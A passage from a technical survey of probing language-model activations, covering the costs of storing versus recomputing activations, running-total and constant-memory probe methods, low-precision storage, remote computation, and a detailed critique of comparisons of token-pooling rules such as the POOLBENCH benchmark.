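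Whether to store activations or recompute them also depends on how often the researcher uses them. Suppose a researcher tries 20 probe designs on one layer of the smaller model, choosing each after seeing the previous result. Recomputing the activations for each design takes 20 forward passes over the corpus, or 3.6 hours. Computing them once and reading them from storage 20 times takes about 54 minutes, not counting the time to write them. For all 32 layers, the 20 readings alone would take 23 hours.

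Recomputing takes much less computation if the researcher knows all the designs in advance, since one forward pass can provide activations for any number of probes. The main risk is that the model, or the exact software that ran it, may no longer be available when someone wants to check a result. Stored activations avoid that problem but cover only the layers and texts that someone saved. As a compromise, lmprobe caches results separately for each prompt, model and layer, so a later experiment has to compute only what is missing.

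If a model is too large for a machine's memory, loading its weights from disk adds to the running time. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, lmprobe takes about 18 seconds to load one of the large layers. It therefore runs the entire dataset through one layer before loading the next. According to its guide, 20,000 prompts then take roughly as long as 100, which can be true only while loading takes much longer than the arithmetic. This method also has to store the current vectors of every token in the dataset, because the next layer needs them. For the example corpus and a width of 4,096, these vectors take up 131 GB, even if the researcher saves only averages.

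### Why two probe teams gave opposite advice

Two papers from January 2026 disagree about whether to store activations or recompute them. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing them on disk because it makes trying new probe designs much faster. Cunningham and colleagues recommend recomputing them inside the training loop. In their experience, moving activations from the accelerator's memory to ordinary memory or remote storage caused far longer delays than generating them again. They also tested several probe variants at the same time on each fresh batch of activations.

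Kramár and colleagues point out that the number of layers can explain the disagreement. Their probes use activations from a single layer, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' probes use many layers, which multiplies both storage and loading time. The estimates above support this explanation. At least with disks of ordinary speed, loading stored activations is faster than recomputing them for one layer but slower for all layers.

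Kramár and colleagues trained each probe for 1,000 passes over the training data, loading the activations once. Recomputing the example corpus 1,000 times would take more than seven days. Storing the activations also meant that they needed large machines only to extract them from Gemini. They then trained the probes on small sets of TPUs (Google's accelerators) and evaluated them on ordinary processors.

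Long prompts removed much of this advantage. Some prompts had up to a million tokens, and at a width of 4,096, the activations for one that long take up 8.2 GB per layer. The training set no longer fit in the TPUs' memory, so the team had to keep moving data in and out during training. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

They had to use smaller batches, and they alternated between datasets to keep the mix of short and long prompts steady within each pass. A custom loading system that improved reading speed, padding and scheduling raised accelerator utilisation about fivefold. Even so, they preferred probe designs that needed only short prompts for training and came close to the accuracy of a probe trained on long ones. That choice saves most of the resources, but if a study trains only on short texts, its results can't show whether a failure on long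 ones comes from the probe's design or from its training data.

### Activation stores for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders need far more activations for training than probes do. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of open sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, used activations from 4 to 16 billion tokens to train each one. In 32-bit precision, the activations for 8 billion tokens at one position in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model take up about 100 TiB (1 TiB is about 1.1 TB). Across all layers and positions of the two smaller Gemma 2 models, the total is about 17 PiB, or 17,000 TiB.

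The team nevertheless chose to store activations, because they calculated that keeping them for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them. They expected this to hold in general, except when there is too little disk space, the disks are too slow, or all hyperparameters (training settings) are known in advance. Training a single autoencoder on the 9-billion-parameter model without waiting for data required reading more than 1 GiB per second, so the team set up shared servers that read each batch once and passed it to several training runs.

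Their general rule does not hold at every price. According to an undated forum post, *training a sparse autoencoder in less than 30 minutes*, snapshot storage on Amazon's cloud costs about $1.71 per terabyte per day. At that rate, storing one layer of the example corpus costs $0.22 a day. If an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, recomputing the layer costs $0.53, which is less than storing it for three days. A disk that reads 1 GB per second adds about $11 a day, according to the post. The Gemma Scope team kept its data on hard drives, which were probably much cheaper per terabyte. A study that rents its hardware should calculate its own costs.

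Newer work suggests that training may not require such large stores. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov report in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* that a sparse autoencoder's quality depends mainly on the number of different activations it is trained on. Beyond a certain number, reusing the same small store worked as well as generating new activations. For researchers who do need large stores, Tilde Research's open-source system *Activault* keeps activations in cloud object storage. Its developers claim that it cuts the cost of managing activations by a factor of 4 to 8 and handles datasets of petabytes (thousands of terabytes).

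### Running totals instead of stored tokens

Some probes need only a few sums over the data, so a researcher can use every token without storing any of them. Ridge regression, for example, fits a linear probe by minimising squared error plus a penalty λ on large weights. If h₁, …, hₙ are activations and y₁, …, yₙ their labels, all with their averages subtracted, the best weights are

w = (C + λI)⁻¹ c, where C = Σ hᵢhᵢᵀ and c = Σ yᵢhᵢ.

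C holds the sum of products for each pair of coordinates, I is the identity matrix, and c is a single vector. At a width of 4,096, C has 16.8 million entries, which take 67 MB in 32-bit precision regardless of how many tokens the study uses. Totals for all 32 layers take 2.1 GB instead of 4.2 TB.

The averages are not known until the end, but the totals can still grow one token at a time. Let μ be the running mean and M the running matrix of products around it. For each new activation h,

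μₙ = μₙ₋₁ + (h − μₙ₋₁) / n

Mₙ = Mₙ₋₁ + (h − μₙ₋₁)(h − μₙ)ᵀ.

For the one-dimensional values 2, 4 and 9, the mean goes from 2 to 3 to 5, and M goes from 0 to 2 to 26. Computing M directly from the final mean also gives (2 − 5)² + (4 − 5)² + (9 − 5)² = 26. After the last token, M equals C in the ridge formula, and M/n is the covariance matrix. A similar update gives c.

Linear discriminant analysis needs almost the same totals. It sets the weight vector w = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two class means and S is the covariance of activations around their own class mean. Computing w requires storing only two running means and one matrix. The covariance matrix also gives the principal components.

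LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) edits activations so that no linear probe can predict a chosen property better than a constant guess, while changing the activations as little as possible on average. Its formula requires only the mean and covariance matrix of the activations and their covariance with the labels, all of which can be computed from totals over the dataset.

Updating the matrix at all 32 layers takes about 1.1 billion operations per token, which adds 7% to the forward pass of an 8-billion-parameter model. Because of rounding, a 32-bit floating-point total that grows by 1 at a time stops growing at 16,777,216, barely above the 16 million tokens in the example. Keeping the totals in 64-bit precision avoids this but doubles the size of each matrix to 134 MB.

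This method saves no space on small datasets. At a width of 4,096, the 32-bit matrix takes up as much space as 8,192 activation vectors in 16-bit precision, so a study with one final-token vector for each of 2,000 texts is better off keeping the vectors.

Keeping only running totals rules out probes that need individual examples again during training. These include small neural networks, attention probes, and logistic regression, which most of the truth studies use. Each training step of logistic regression depends on the current prediction for every example. Adding a new label later also requires another pass over the data, because the running total c depends on the labels.

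Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, remains possible if the researcher keeps separate totals for each part. The training totals are the overall totals minus those of the held-out part. The researcher can also compute squared error on the held-out part from its totals, but not the AUROC, which depends on how individual examples rank. The simplest solution is to store the test set in full, which takes 13 GB per layer if it is a tenth of the example corpus.

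### Running an attention probe in constant memory

Kramár and colleagues show that a trained attention probe can process a text of any length while storing only two numbers per head (one learned set of weights), even though the weight it gives each token depends on all the others.

For each token j, a head computes a relevance score sⱼ and a value vⱼ. Its output after n tokens is the average of the values, weighted by e^(sⱼ):

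Aₙ = (e^(s₁)v₁ + … + e^(sₙ)vₙ) / Zₙ, where Zₙ = e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ).

The numerator equals ZₙAₙ, so the probe can recover it without the earlier tokens. A new token adds e^(sₙ₊₁)vₙ₊₁ to the numerator and e^(sₙ₊₁) to the denominator:

Aₙ₊₁ = (ZₙAₙ + e^(sₙ₊₁)vₙ₊₁) / Zₙ₊₁.

Since Zₙ = Zₙ₊₁ − e^(sₙ₊₁), this simplifies to

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + β(vₙ₊₁ − Aₙ), where β = e^(sₙ₊₁) / Zₙ₊₁.

Each new token moves the output towards its value by a fraction β, the token's share of the total weight so far. Suppose three tokens have weights e^(sⱼ) of 1, 3 and 4 and values of 2, −2 and 3. After the first token, the output A is 2 and the total weight Z is 1. The second token has β = 3/4 and moves A to −1, and the third has β = 4/8 and moves A to 1. The full formula gives the same result, (1×2 − 3×2 + 4×3) / 8 = 1.

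A score of 89 is already enough for e^(s) to exceed the largest 32-bit number. Kramár and colleagues therefore store ℓ = ln Z instead of Z and update it as

ℓₙ₊₁ = m + ln(e^(ℓₙ − m) + e^(sₙ₊₁ − m)),

where m is the larger of ℓₙ and sₙ₊₁. No exponent is then above zero, and β is e^(sₙ₊₁ − ℓₙ₊₁). A related design takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. It must also remember the scores of the last ten tokens and the highest average so far.

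This method works for running a probe but not for training one. Each training step changes the probe's weights, which changes every token's score and value, so training still needs the activations. The method also does not extend to probes that stack several layers of attention.

After such a run, nobody can tell which token caused a high output. Saving sⱼ and vⱼ for every token would preserve that information and would take 4 bytes per token per head in 16-bit precision, or 64 MB per head for the example corpus. A different probe would still require a new forward pass.

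### Fewer bits per number

Storing activations in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the size of the array without removing any entries. lmprobe's *Caching* guide says this has a negligible effect on accuracy but reports no test. *Gemma Scope* tested a related change, running its language models and autoencoders in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. The autoencoders reconstructed activations about as well as they did in 32 bits, the precision used for all training.

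In *General Purpose Text Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models for Scalable Inference*, Du, Ott and colleagues (2020) wanted to classify the same texts in many ways without running a large model each time. The model they used, RoBERTa-large, has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, so an input of 50 tokens produces about 2.3 MB of activations at 16-bit precision. Averaging over layers reduced this to about 100 KB, and keeping a single vector for the whole input reduced it to 2 KB.

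Du and colleagues stored the activations with fewer bits and trained small classifiers on them for 14 tasks. With 8 bits per number, the average accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Using 1 bit, which records only whether each number is positive or negative, made the data 16 times smaller than at 16-bit precision and lowered the average accuracy to 88.0%. With 1 bit, accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points for sentiment but by 1.1 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

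Rounding probably does so little harm because a classifier adds up many coordinates, and their rounding errors partly cancel. But the result may not carry over to probes on today's models. Du and colleagues trained the model on 13 of the tasks before testing it on the remaining one, which may have made the relevant differences unusually easy to detect. They also used classifiers with learned attention and a non-linear layer rather than linear probes.

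In one comparison, a distilled model, a smaller network trained to imitate a large one, needed a seventh of the large model's computation but had to run once for each task. Sharing the large model's activations across tasks therefore required less computation overall once there were more than about seven tasks. For the same reason, storing activations suits probing studies that test many properties on the same texts.

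Storing activations at low precision rules out analyses of small differences. In bfloat16, neighbouring values between 512 and 1,024 are 4 apart, so rounding often removes a change of 1 in a coordinate of that size. This matters when a researcher compares two nearly identical prompts, or tests whether different prompts ever produce the same vector. Storing only the sign of each coordinate discards its size and the length of the activation vector. A probe may still decode a property from the signs, but this does not show that the property is linear in the original activations. The signs also cannot show how large a steering vector should be.

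### Computing on a remote server

Researchers who cannot run a large model themselves can reduce its activations on the remote machine that runs it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a software library (NNsight) and a shared computing service (NDIF) for this purpose. A researcher writes ordinary code that reads or changes activations, and NNsight converts the code into a description of the experiment and sends it to NDIF. The service runs the experiment on a model that is already loaded and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving.

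Sending one layer of the example corpus would take 36 minutes over a network that carries 60 MB per second, the speed in one test. Sending all 32 layers would take more than 19 hours. Sending only one pooled vector per passage would take about 5 seconds per layer. NNsight can run training loops on the server, so a researcher could train the probe there and download only its weights.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, a service that sends activations to the user's computer to be changed and then back to the server. The two were about equally fast when the user only wanted the model's final activations, but NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed activations midway, because it made the changes and computed the results on the server. Communication added about the same delay for models of all sizes. For models with 3 billion parameters or more, NDIF ran these experiments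 faster than the researchers' own computing node.

This approach limits which models a study can examine, since NDIF hosts only some models with public weights. It also makes the choice of reduction hard to change later. A researcher who downloaded only activations averaged across tokens and later wants to know which token carried the property has to rerun the experiment, which is possible only while NDIF still hosts the model.

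## Controlled comparisons of ways to pool tokens

Researchers who store one vector per text must choose a pooling rule before they train a probe. In the calculations above, the mean works better when every token carries a faint signal, and the maximum works better when one token carries a strong signal, but researchers seldom know in advance which case they have. Experiments on real activations can help if they vary only the pooling rule. Few experiments do this, and the best rule differs between them.

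### Learned and windowed rules

Several pooling rules fall between the mean and the maximum, or weight each token by an amount learned from the training data. In the formulas below, zⱼ = w · hⱼ + b is a linear probe's score for token j.

*Score-weighted averaging* gives more weight to tokens with higher scores:

S = (e^(κz₁)z₁ + … + e^(κzₙ)zₙ) / (e^(κz₁) + … + e^(κzₙ))

The researcher chooses κ. With κ = 0, S is the plain mean, and S approaches the maximum as κ grows. For four tokens with scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the maximum is 2, while κ = 1 gives an S of 1.42.

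The *maximum of rolling means* averages the scores in every window of m consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average:

R = the largest value of (zₜ + zₜ₊₁ + … + zₜ₊ₘ₋₁) / m over all starting points t

McKenzie and colleagues, who believe they were the first to use these two rules in activation probes, set m to 40. A single extreme score then counts for only a fortieth of its value, which protects the rule against heavy-tailed noise. A paragraph of 40 relevant tokens still counts in full, however long the rest of the text is.

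*Attention pooling* is the weighted average that Kramár and colleagues compute one token at a time, with a weight of e^(relevance score) for each token's value. Two learned directions, q and v, determine the score and the value of token j:

relevance score = q · hⱼ + pj

value = v · hⱼ

The number p is a learned preference for later or earlier positions in EleutherAI's probe. McKenzie and colleagues did not include it. A probe can have several heads, each with its own q, v and p, and adds up their outputs. If q and p are both zero, every token gets the same weight, which is mean pooling. If p is very large, only the last token counts.

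When a probe scores each word's weight separately from its content, one word can change how much another affects the classification. In one prompt shown by McKenzie and colleagues, "jammer" had the highest content score for high stakes, but "research" and "purposes" had the largest weights, so the probe classified the prompt as low-stakes.

*Covariance pooling* keeps how coordinates vary together across a text's tokens. With h̄ as the mean vector, it replaces the text with the matrix

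C = [(h₁ − h̄)(h₁ − h̄)ᵀ + … + (hₙ − h̄)(hₙ − h̄)ᵀ] / n.

Suppose one text has the token vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both have a mean of (0, 0) and a coordinate-wise maximum of (1, 1), so neither mean nor max pooling can distinguish them. But the covariance between the two coordinates is +1 in the first text and −1 in the second. The drawback is that the covariance matrix C is large. At a width of 4,096, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, five times as many numbers as all the activations of a 400-token text at that layer. A researcher would have to project the activations to a few dozen dimensions first. With 32 dimensions, C has 528 distinct entries.

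### Nineteen rules on the same passages

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) is the broadest comparison of this kind. It has 37,693 passages from 20 public datasets and covers 17 concepts, including academic tone, toxicity, film-review sentiment, hedging ("perhaps", "may") and causal connectives. Most passages have 300 to 500 tokens. The comparison uses Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

For each concept, Agarwal took about 700 positive and 700 negative passages and split them into five parts, then trained a logistic probe on four parts and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each part had been the test set. For each model, Agarwal used only the layer where mean pooling did best on average. The passages, the layer and the kind of probe stayed the same for all 19 pooling rules. The table gives the average AUROC over concepts and models for 13 of these rules.

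| Rule | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical mean: average each quarter of the text, then average the four results | 0.780 |
| Ten attention heads chosen with the training labels | 0.773 |
| Mean weighted by the model's own attention | 0.770 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.770 |
| Mean of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | 0.768 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.766 |
| Randomly chosen tokens | 0.765 |
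| Last token | 0.764 |
| Mean of the last 4 tokens | 0.760 |
| Coordinate-wise maximum | 0.748 |
| Mean of tokens in names | 0.738 |
| Mean weighted towards rare words, with the first principal component removed | 0.606 |
| First token | 0.502 |

The first token works poorly because it is the same marker at the start of every text. It also has unusually large activations, which matters when a researcher reduces the number of dimensions. The rule that gives rare words more weight also does badly. This is more likely due to its removal of the first principal component than to the reduced weight of common words, which is Agarwal's explanation. Averaging only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs drops most of the common words entirely, yet barely hurts performance.

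Otherwise, the differences are small. The hierarchical mean leads the last token by 0.016. This difference is statistically significant in Agarwal's test, but the differences among the best few rules are not. Agarwal concludes that the hierarchical mean is the best general-purpose choice and that the common practice of using the last token is a mistake, but the detailed results support only part of this conclusion.

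### Scores below chance

Five concepts have average AUROCs of roughly 0.4: causation (0.389), hedging (0.405), contrast (0.408), legal formality (0.412) and negation. If 1,400 labels were random, the AUROC would typically fall within 0.015 of 0.5, so a score of 0.39 means that the probes ranked the two classes backwards far more consistently than chance would explain. Agarwal instead describes the five averages as near chance and concludes that the models do not represent these concepts well at the chosen layer.

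How Agarwal made the negative examples could explain this. For these five concepts, each negative passage is a copy of a positive one without the relevant words. "The road was closed because it snowed" might become "The road was closed. It snowed." The two versions have almost the same activations but opposite labels. If passages go into the five parts at random, the other version of a test passage is in the training data about 80% of the time. With 1,400 examples and thousands of dimensions, the probe can memorise individual passages, and so learn the opposite label for a near-copy of the test passage.

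Other results fit this explanation. The first token, which contains nothing to memorise, scores about 0.50 on these concepts. A small neural network, which can memorise more easily than a linear probe, scores even lower. Frustration, another concept with rewritten negatives, reaches about 0.87 with most rules, perhaps because softening an angry review changes more of the text. A simple check would be to keep both versions of a passage in the same part, as Sadeghi and Becker did with all answers to a question. Until someone does this, the low scores are not evidence that the activations lack these concepts.

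They also distort the ranking of the rules. On a concept where every probe ranks the classes backwards, the rule that keeps the least information about the passage ranks first because its score is closest to 0.5. On Llama, the uninformative first token ranks above all 18 other rules for causation, hedging, legal formality and negation. The first token's average rank across the benchmark is 13.00, slightly better than the last token's 13.12.

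The hierarchical mean's lead depends heavily on the same concepts. On Llama, almost nine-tenths of its advantage over the plain mean comes from six concepts on which both rules score below 0.5 (the five above and conditional statements). On the other eleven concepts, the average scores are 0.959 for the hierarchical mean, 0.956 for the plain mean and 0.950 for the last token.

The significance test has a related weakness, because it leaves out four of the six concepts that Agarwal calls neither too easy nor too hard, where the choice of rule should matter most. Agarwal excluded concepts that seemed to need a non-linear probe, including toxicity, deference, frustration and film-review sentiment. Of the eleven concepts left in the test, six are so easy that most rules score close to 1, and four others are conditional statements, causation, contrast and hedging.

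### What else the detailed results show

Agarwal reports that the hierarchical mean beats the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 for all six medium-difficulty concepts on every model. The full results contradict this. On Llama, only toxicity has a gap in that range (0.075), and the last token beats the hierarchical mean for film reviews (0.934 against 0.898) and conditional statements (0.693 against 0.492). On Gemma, the last token also does better for conditional statements (0.753 against 0.534).

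The difference in score between the hierarchical mean and the plain mean is also hard to explain. If the number of tokens is divisible by four, the published formula gives exactly the plain mean. For a text of 401 tokens, it makes three chunks of 101 tokens and one of 98, so each token in the last chunk gets 3% more weight than tokens in the other chunks. Such a small change seems unlikely to raise the score for conditional statements on Llama from 0.416 to 0.492, so the code may do something other than what the formula describes.

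Several other rules have similar problems:

- A rule that should select tokens by grammatical dependency found no dependencies in any passage, so it always returned the plain mean. Agarwal discloses this and counts 18 working rules.
- Two rules have the same formula, the first token's vector, but score 0.502 and 0.663.
- The rule that selects ten attention heads has the same scores on Gemma as the attention-weighted mean, concept after concept.
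- Agarwal defines the random rule as a single random token, but its scores follow those of the mean to within about 0.001 on many concepts. It probably averages a random sample of tokens. If so, the result suggests that a sample of a passage's tokens can stand in for all of them.

A few concepts still show large differences that make sense.

| Concept and model | Last token | Mean | Coordinate-wise maximum |
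|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Llama | 0.834 | 0.905 | 0.775 |
| Film-review sentiment, Llama | 0.934 | 0.878 | 0.839 |
| Film-review sentiment, Gemma | 0.905 | 0.922 | 0.887 |
| Numerical precision, Llama | 0.963 | 0.977 | 0.993 |

For numerical precision, the maximum does best because the negative passages contain no digits, so a single digit anywhere is enough to determine the label. On the same film reviews, the last token works better for some models and the mean for others, so it is risky to reuse a pooling rule from a study of another model.

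Conditional statements show the clearest effect of position. On Gemma, the AUROC is 0.811 for the mean of the last 4 tokens, 0.784 for the last 8, 0.714 for the last 16 and 0.421 for the whole passage. Something near the end of the passages separates the classes, and averaging over more tokens hides it. The model may gather information about conditions there, or the rewritten passages may end differently, for example at a different point in a sentence. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

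The benchmark is good evidence that the first token is useless, that the mean and the last token often perform similarly, and that large differences depend on the concept. It is weak evidence for any ranking of the best dozen rules. It has a single author and covers only base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nearly all its passages have similar lengths, so it provides little evidence about how the best rule changes with length.

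### Layers, directions and steering in PoolBench

Agarwal tested three layers per model and reports rank correlations of 0.961 to 0.990 between layers, where 1 would mean an identical order. These correlations may not be strong evidence that the order of the pooling rules is the same at every layer, because they cover all 323 combinations of 17 concepts and 19 rules. Academic tone scores close to 1 and causation about 0.4 with almost any rule. If this is true at every layer, the correlation will be high even if the order of the rules within each concept changes between layers.

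A second measure of agreement between layers, the intraclass correlation, averages 0.86 to 0.92 across concepts, depending on the model. It drops as low as 0.34 for contrast and causation on Llama. Even a high value may partly reflect the few rules that do badly everywhere. Researchers choosing between the mean and the last token should therefore not assume that a result from one layer applies to another.

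Agarwal also compared four methods of computing a concept's direction from the pooled vectors. The average AUROC was 0.737 for the difference between the two class means, 0.731 for logistic regression, 0.706 for principal component analysis and 0.591 for RepE, a representation-engineering method. Agarwal concludes that the choice of method matters about nine times as much as the choice of pooling rule. But that figure compares the gap between the best and worst methods with the gap between the best pooling rule and the last token, which ranks in the middle of the pooling rules. The gap between the best and worst pooling rules is 0.278, almost twice the gap between the best and worst methods. Among the options most researchers would consider, neither choice makes much difference on average.

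The benchmark's most useful result may be about steering. Agarwal added each concept's direction to the activations at 12 strengths while the model answered 10 prompts, and a separate classifier counted the output tokens that expressed the concept. The measure was

(concept tokens with steering − concept tokens without steering) / all output tokens.

Most average steering effects were within 0.05 of zero. For bureaucratic language on Llama, the hierarchical mean had an AUROC of 1.000, but steering with its direction reduced the share of bureaucratic tokens by 0.092. For numerical precision, steering with the plain mean's direction increased the corresponding share by 0.101. The rule that selects attention heads came second for detection, but its steering effect was close to zero or negative on Llama and Gemma. Plain averaging had the most consistent effects. Where steering had a measurable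 effect, it generally did not increase a neighbouring concept much more than the intended one.

High AUROC is therefore a poor guide to whether a direction can steer the model. The experiment can't establish Agarwal's further claim that the weak steering comes from a fundamental limit of the representation. On Llama, the chosen layer was 31, the last layer counting from 0, so no later layer could process the added direction. An earlier layer might have worked better. The rules' steering effects also differed by only 0.005 to 0.015, which Agarwal acknowledges is barely distinguishable from the noise of text generation.

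### Why other comparisons favour different rules

McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules in probes that detect high-stakes conversations. They trained each probe three times on synthetic conversations and tested it on six other datasets. Attention pooling, score-weighted averaging and the mean did best and differed only slightly. The last token did consistently badly, and the gap between it and the mean was much larger than in PoolBench.

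They suggest that a judgement about stakes often depends on the whole conversation, and that only the three best rules take all tokens into account. This can't be the full explanation, since the last token's vector can also depend on everything before it. That vector may not contain the information about stakes, or may not contain it in a form that carries over from synthetic conversations to real ones. The two maximum rules nearly matched the best rules on a set of doctor–patient dialogues, where a few words may be enough to reveal the stakes.

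EleutherAI found that whether the mean or the last token works better depends on the dataset. Its researchers probed two small Gemma models on two collections of classification tasks. The mean usually worked better on tasks from a project called MOSAIC, which included news topics, banking questions, product reviews and jailbreak attempts. The last token usually worked better on tasks from *Neurons in a Haystack*, an earlier probing study. The models, layers and training procedure were the same, so the difference must come from the texts and labels. A news article contains words about its topic throughout, which favours the mean. The last token has the advantage when the model has combined the relevant information by the end of the text.

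Attention pooling should in principle handle both cases, because the mean and the last token are special cases of it, but training on a limited set of examples does not necessarily find the best rule. On the MOSAIC tasks, a probe with eight heads mostly beat the mean, while one with a single head had mixed results. On the Haystack tasks, even the probe with eight heads was not clearly better than the last token.

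McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean did best with few training examples, and that attention pooling and score-weighted averaging overtook it only with more. Averaging over all tokens avoids a problem with each of the other two methods. A single attention head has twice as many weights as a linear probe, because it learns both q and v. Score-weighted averaging has no extra directions to learn, but early in training it can put most of the weight on tokens that score highly by chance.

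The training algorithm may also affect the comparison. EleutherAI trained mean-pooled probes with both AdamW and LBFGS, and LBFGS gave better results. Eight-head attention probes always beat the mean-pooled probes trained with AdamW, but beat those trained with LBFGS only in most cases. McKenzie and colleagues used AdamW for every pooling rule, which may have put the mean at a disadvantage, and attention pooling had only a small lead.

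The effect of text length is harder to isolate. Mean pooling should do worse on longer texts if the number of relevant tokens stays the same, because the other tokens dilute them in the average. But PoolBench deliberately keeps length nearly constant, and the other two comparisons changed the task along with the length. A monitoring study varied length directly and provides results on very long prompts.

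All these experiments probe text that the model reads. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, found a clearer advantage for averaging when the model writes the text. They asked Qwen3-14B, a language model, to imagine the scene in a caption, and recorded its final-layer activations for 128 generated tokens. Without training a probe, they calculated the similarity of each pair of captions as the dot product of the language model's two pooled vectors, and did the same for the matching images with an image model. They then measured how well the two sets of similarities agreed, with higher values meaning closer agreement.

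Averaging more generated tokens raised agreement, eventually above that of any single token. Averages that mixed the beginning, middle and end of the generated text did better than any one third of it. The same happened with mathematics problems, science questions and descriptions of proteins. The likely reason is that different tokens contribute different information. The model typically starts with a generic introduction and repeats the prompt before it recalls relevant facts and describes the scene.

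Averaging the *prompt* tokens worked only about as well as using the best individual tokens near the end. The mean includes many vectors from early tokens, which can't reflect the rest of the caption. The pooled prompt scored 0.184, compared with 0.410 for the pooled generated text.

These numbers do not translate directly into probe accuracy, because agreement between similarities depends on the whole vector, whereas a probe can pick out one direction and ignore the rest. Wang and colleagues also warn that averaging can affect the agreement between unrelated sets of vectors, which they checked by adding noise and shuffling the caption-image pairs. Still, their result is a reason to test a rule chosen for prompts before applying it to generated answers, and to state whether "all tokens" includes the prompt, the answer or both.

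### Choosing tokens by meaning

A researcher can select the tokens that should matter for the question being studied, instead of using a fixed position. Suppose a model is asked for Australia's capital and answers, "The capital is Sydney, which lies on the coast." The error is in the word "Sydney", but the last token is the full stop several words later.

Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used this idea to detect wrong answers. They found that information about correctness was strongest at the tokens of the exact answer, and that probes there detected errors better than probes at the usual positions. Their method requires an extra processing step for every text, to locate the answer within a longer response. That step must not use the correct answer, because the choice of token could then reveal the label and the probe's score would no longer measure what the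 activations contain.

The tokens that look most relevant to a reader do not always hold the information. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges et al., 2023) found that models gather the sentiment of a phrase at neutral tokens such as commas and full stops. In a review that begins "The acting was wonderful, …", the comma comes after the emotional word, so its vector can sum up the phrase. Removing punctuation to reduce noise would therefore discard some of the most informative vectors.

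Later comparisons give little support for selecting tokens by grammar or word type as a general rule. In Agarwal's benchmark, keeping only content words, only the last piece of each word, or only subjects, verbs and objects changed the average AUROC by at most 0.003 compared with the plain mean. Keeping only names lowered it by 0.032. For toxicity on Llama, keeping only content words scored 0.858, against 0.905 for the mean. These results are consistent with those of Orgad and colleagues, who chose tokens to fit one particular question, whereas the benchmark applied each filter to all 17 concepts.

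Attention pooling can learn from the labels which tokens to select. On a set of short biographies, EleutherAI's single-head probe gave high weight to words that indicate gender. The weights help a researcher see what the probe relies on, which may be a shortcut rather than the intended property. They describe only the probe, and the network may use different tokens.

### Testing claims about location and vocabulary

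A last-token probe that detects sentiment almost perfectly shows only that the information is available at that position. The model could have computed the sentiment earlier, for example at the word "wonderful", then stored it at the next comma and passed it on through its attention blocks. Probing every token reveals the earliest position at which a probe can read the sentiment, which narrows down where the model computed it. To find out whether later tokens depend on that position, a researcher has to change the activations there and measure the effect at later positions.

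Mean pooling raises a different doubt, because a mean-pooled probe can work by counting words. This is easiest to see before the first layer, where each token's vector is simply the embedding of its vocabulary entry. Let fᵤ be the share of the text's tokens that are vocabulary entry u, and eᵤ the embedding of that entry. The probe's score is then

w · h̄ + b = Σ fᵤ (w · eᵤ) + b.

Each vocabulary entry has a fixed weight, w · eᵤ, so the score depends only on how often each entry occurs. At later layers, the residual stream still includes the embedding, so the mean activation includes the average embedding. The network also adds other information and may partly cancel the embedding, so a high score from a mean-pooled probe doesn't show which part the probe used.

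This objection applies to several of Agarwal's easiest concepts. For academic tone, the positive examples are research abstracts and the negative ones are Reddit posts. For bureaucratic language, they are summaries of bills and Yelp reviews. Agarwal also rejected negative passages that contained any of a concept's typical words, which makes those words even more predictive of the label. An AUROC of 1.000 on such data shows that the two sources are easy to tell apart, but a classifier based on word counts might do just as well. Agarwal did mask words linked to *other* concepts and found that most scores hardly changed. That checks for confusion between concepts, but not whether a concept's own vocabulary is enough to produce these scores.

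A word-count baseline, one version of the floor that Garg proposes, tests this directly. The researcher trains a classifier on how often each word occurs, using the same training and test texts as the probe. McKenzie and colleagues used a word-count classifier earlier in the process, to clean their training data. Their first synthetic conversations relied too much on certain words, so they removed examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" gave the label away. Their probe still flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors until they deleted the word "emergency".

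An untrained network provides a second baseline. The researcher gives every weight a random value, runs the same texts through the network, pools the activations in the same way and trains the same kind of probe. Random layers still give different tokens different vectors, so the mean retains much information about which words occurred. If a probe on the random network does as well as one on the trained network, the result is not evidence that the network learned the property in training. Unlike a simple word count, the random network also mixes neighbouring tokens, so the two baselines cover different cases.

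Pairs of texts with the same words in a different order are a stricter test. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have identical word counts, so a word-count classifier must give them the same score. If a mean-pooled probe tells such sentences apart by who did the biting, it must be using something the network computed from word order. The random network is still a necessary comparison, because its attention blocks also make each token's vector depend on the tokens before it.

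## Comparisons of layer choice and sample size

Pooling the tokens leaves one vector per text for every layer of the model. Most probing studies keep only one layer and train on a small sample of texts. Picking the best of many layers inflates a probe's score, and the number of training examples can determine whether a trained network's activations look more informative than a random network's.

### Ways to reduce the layers

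A researcher can choose one layer in advance, try every layer and keep the best (a sweep), try only every k-th layer, or combine several layers in one probe.

Peters and colleagues (2018) combined layers with a learned weighted sum in *Deep Contextualized Word Representations*, which introduced the language model ELMo. Let v₀ be a token's embedding and v₁, …, v_L its activations at layers 1 to L. The probe receives

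z = γ(s₀v₀ + s₁v₁ + … + s_Lv_L), where sₗ = e^(aₗ) / (e^(a₀) + … + e^(a_L)).

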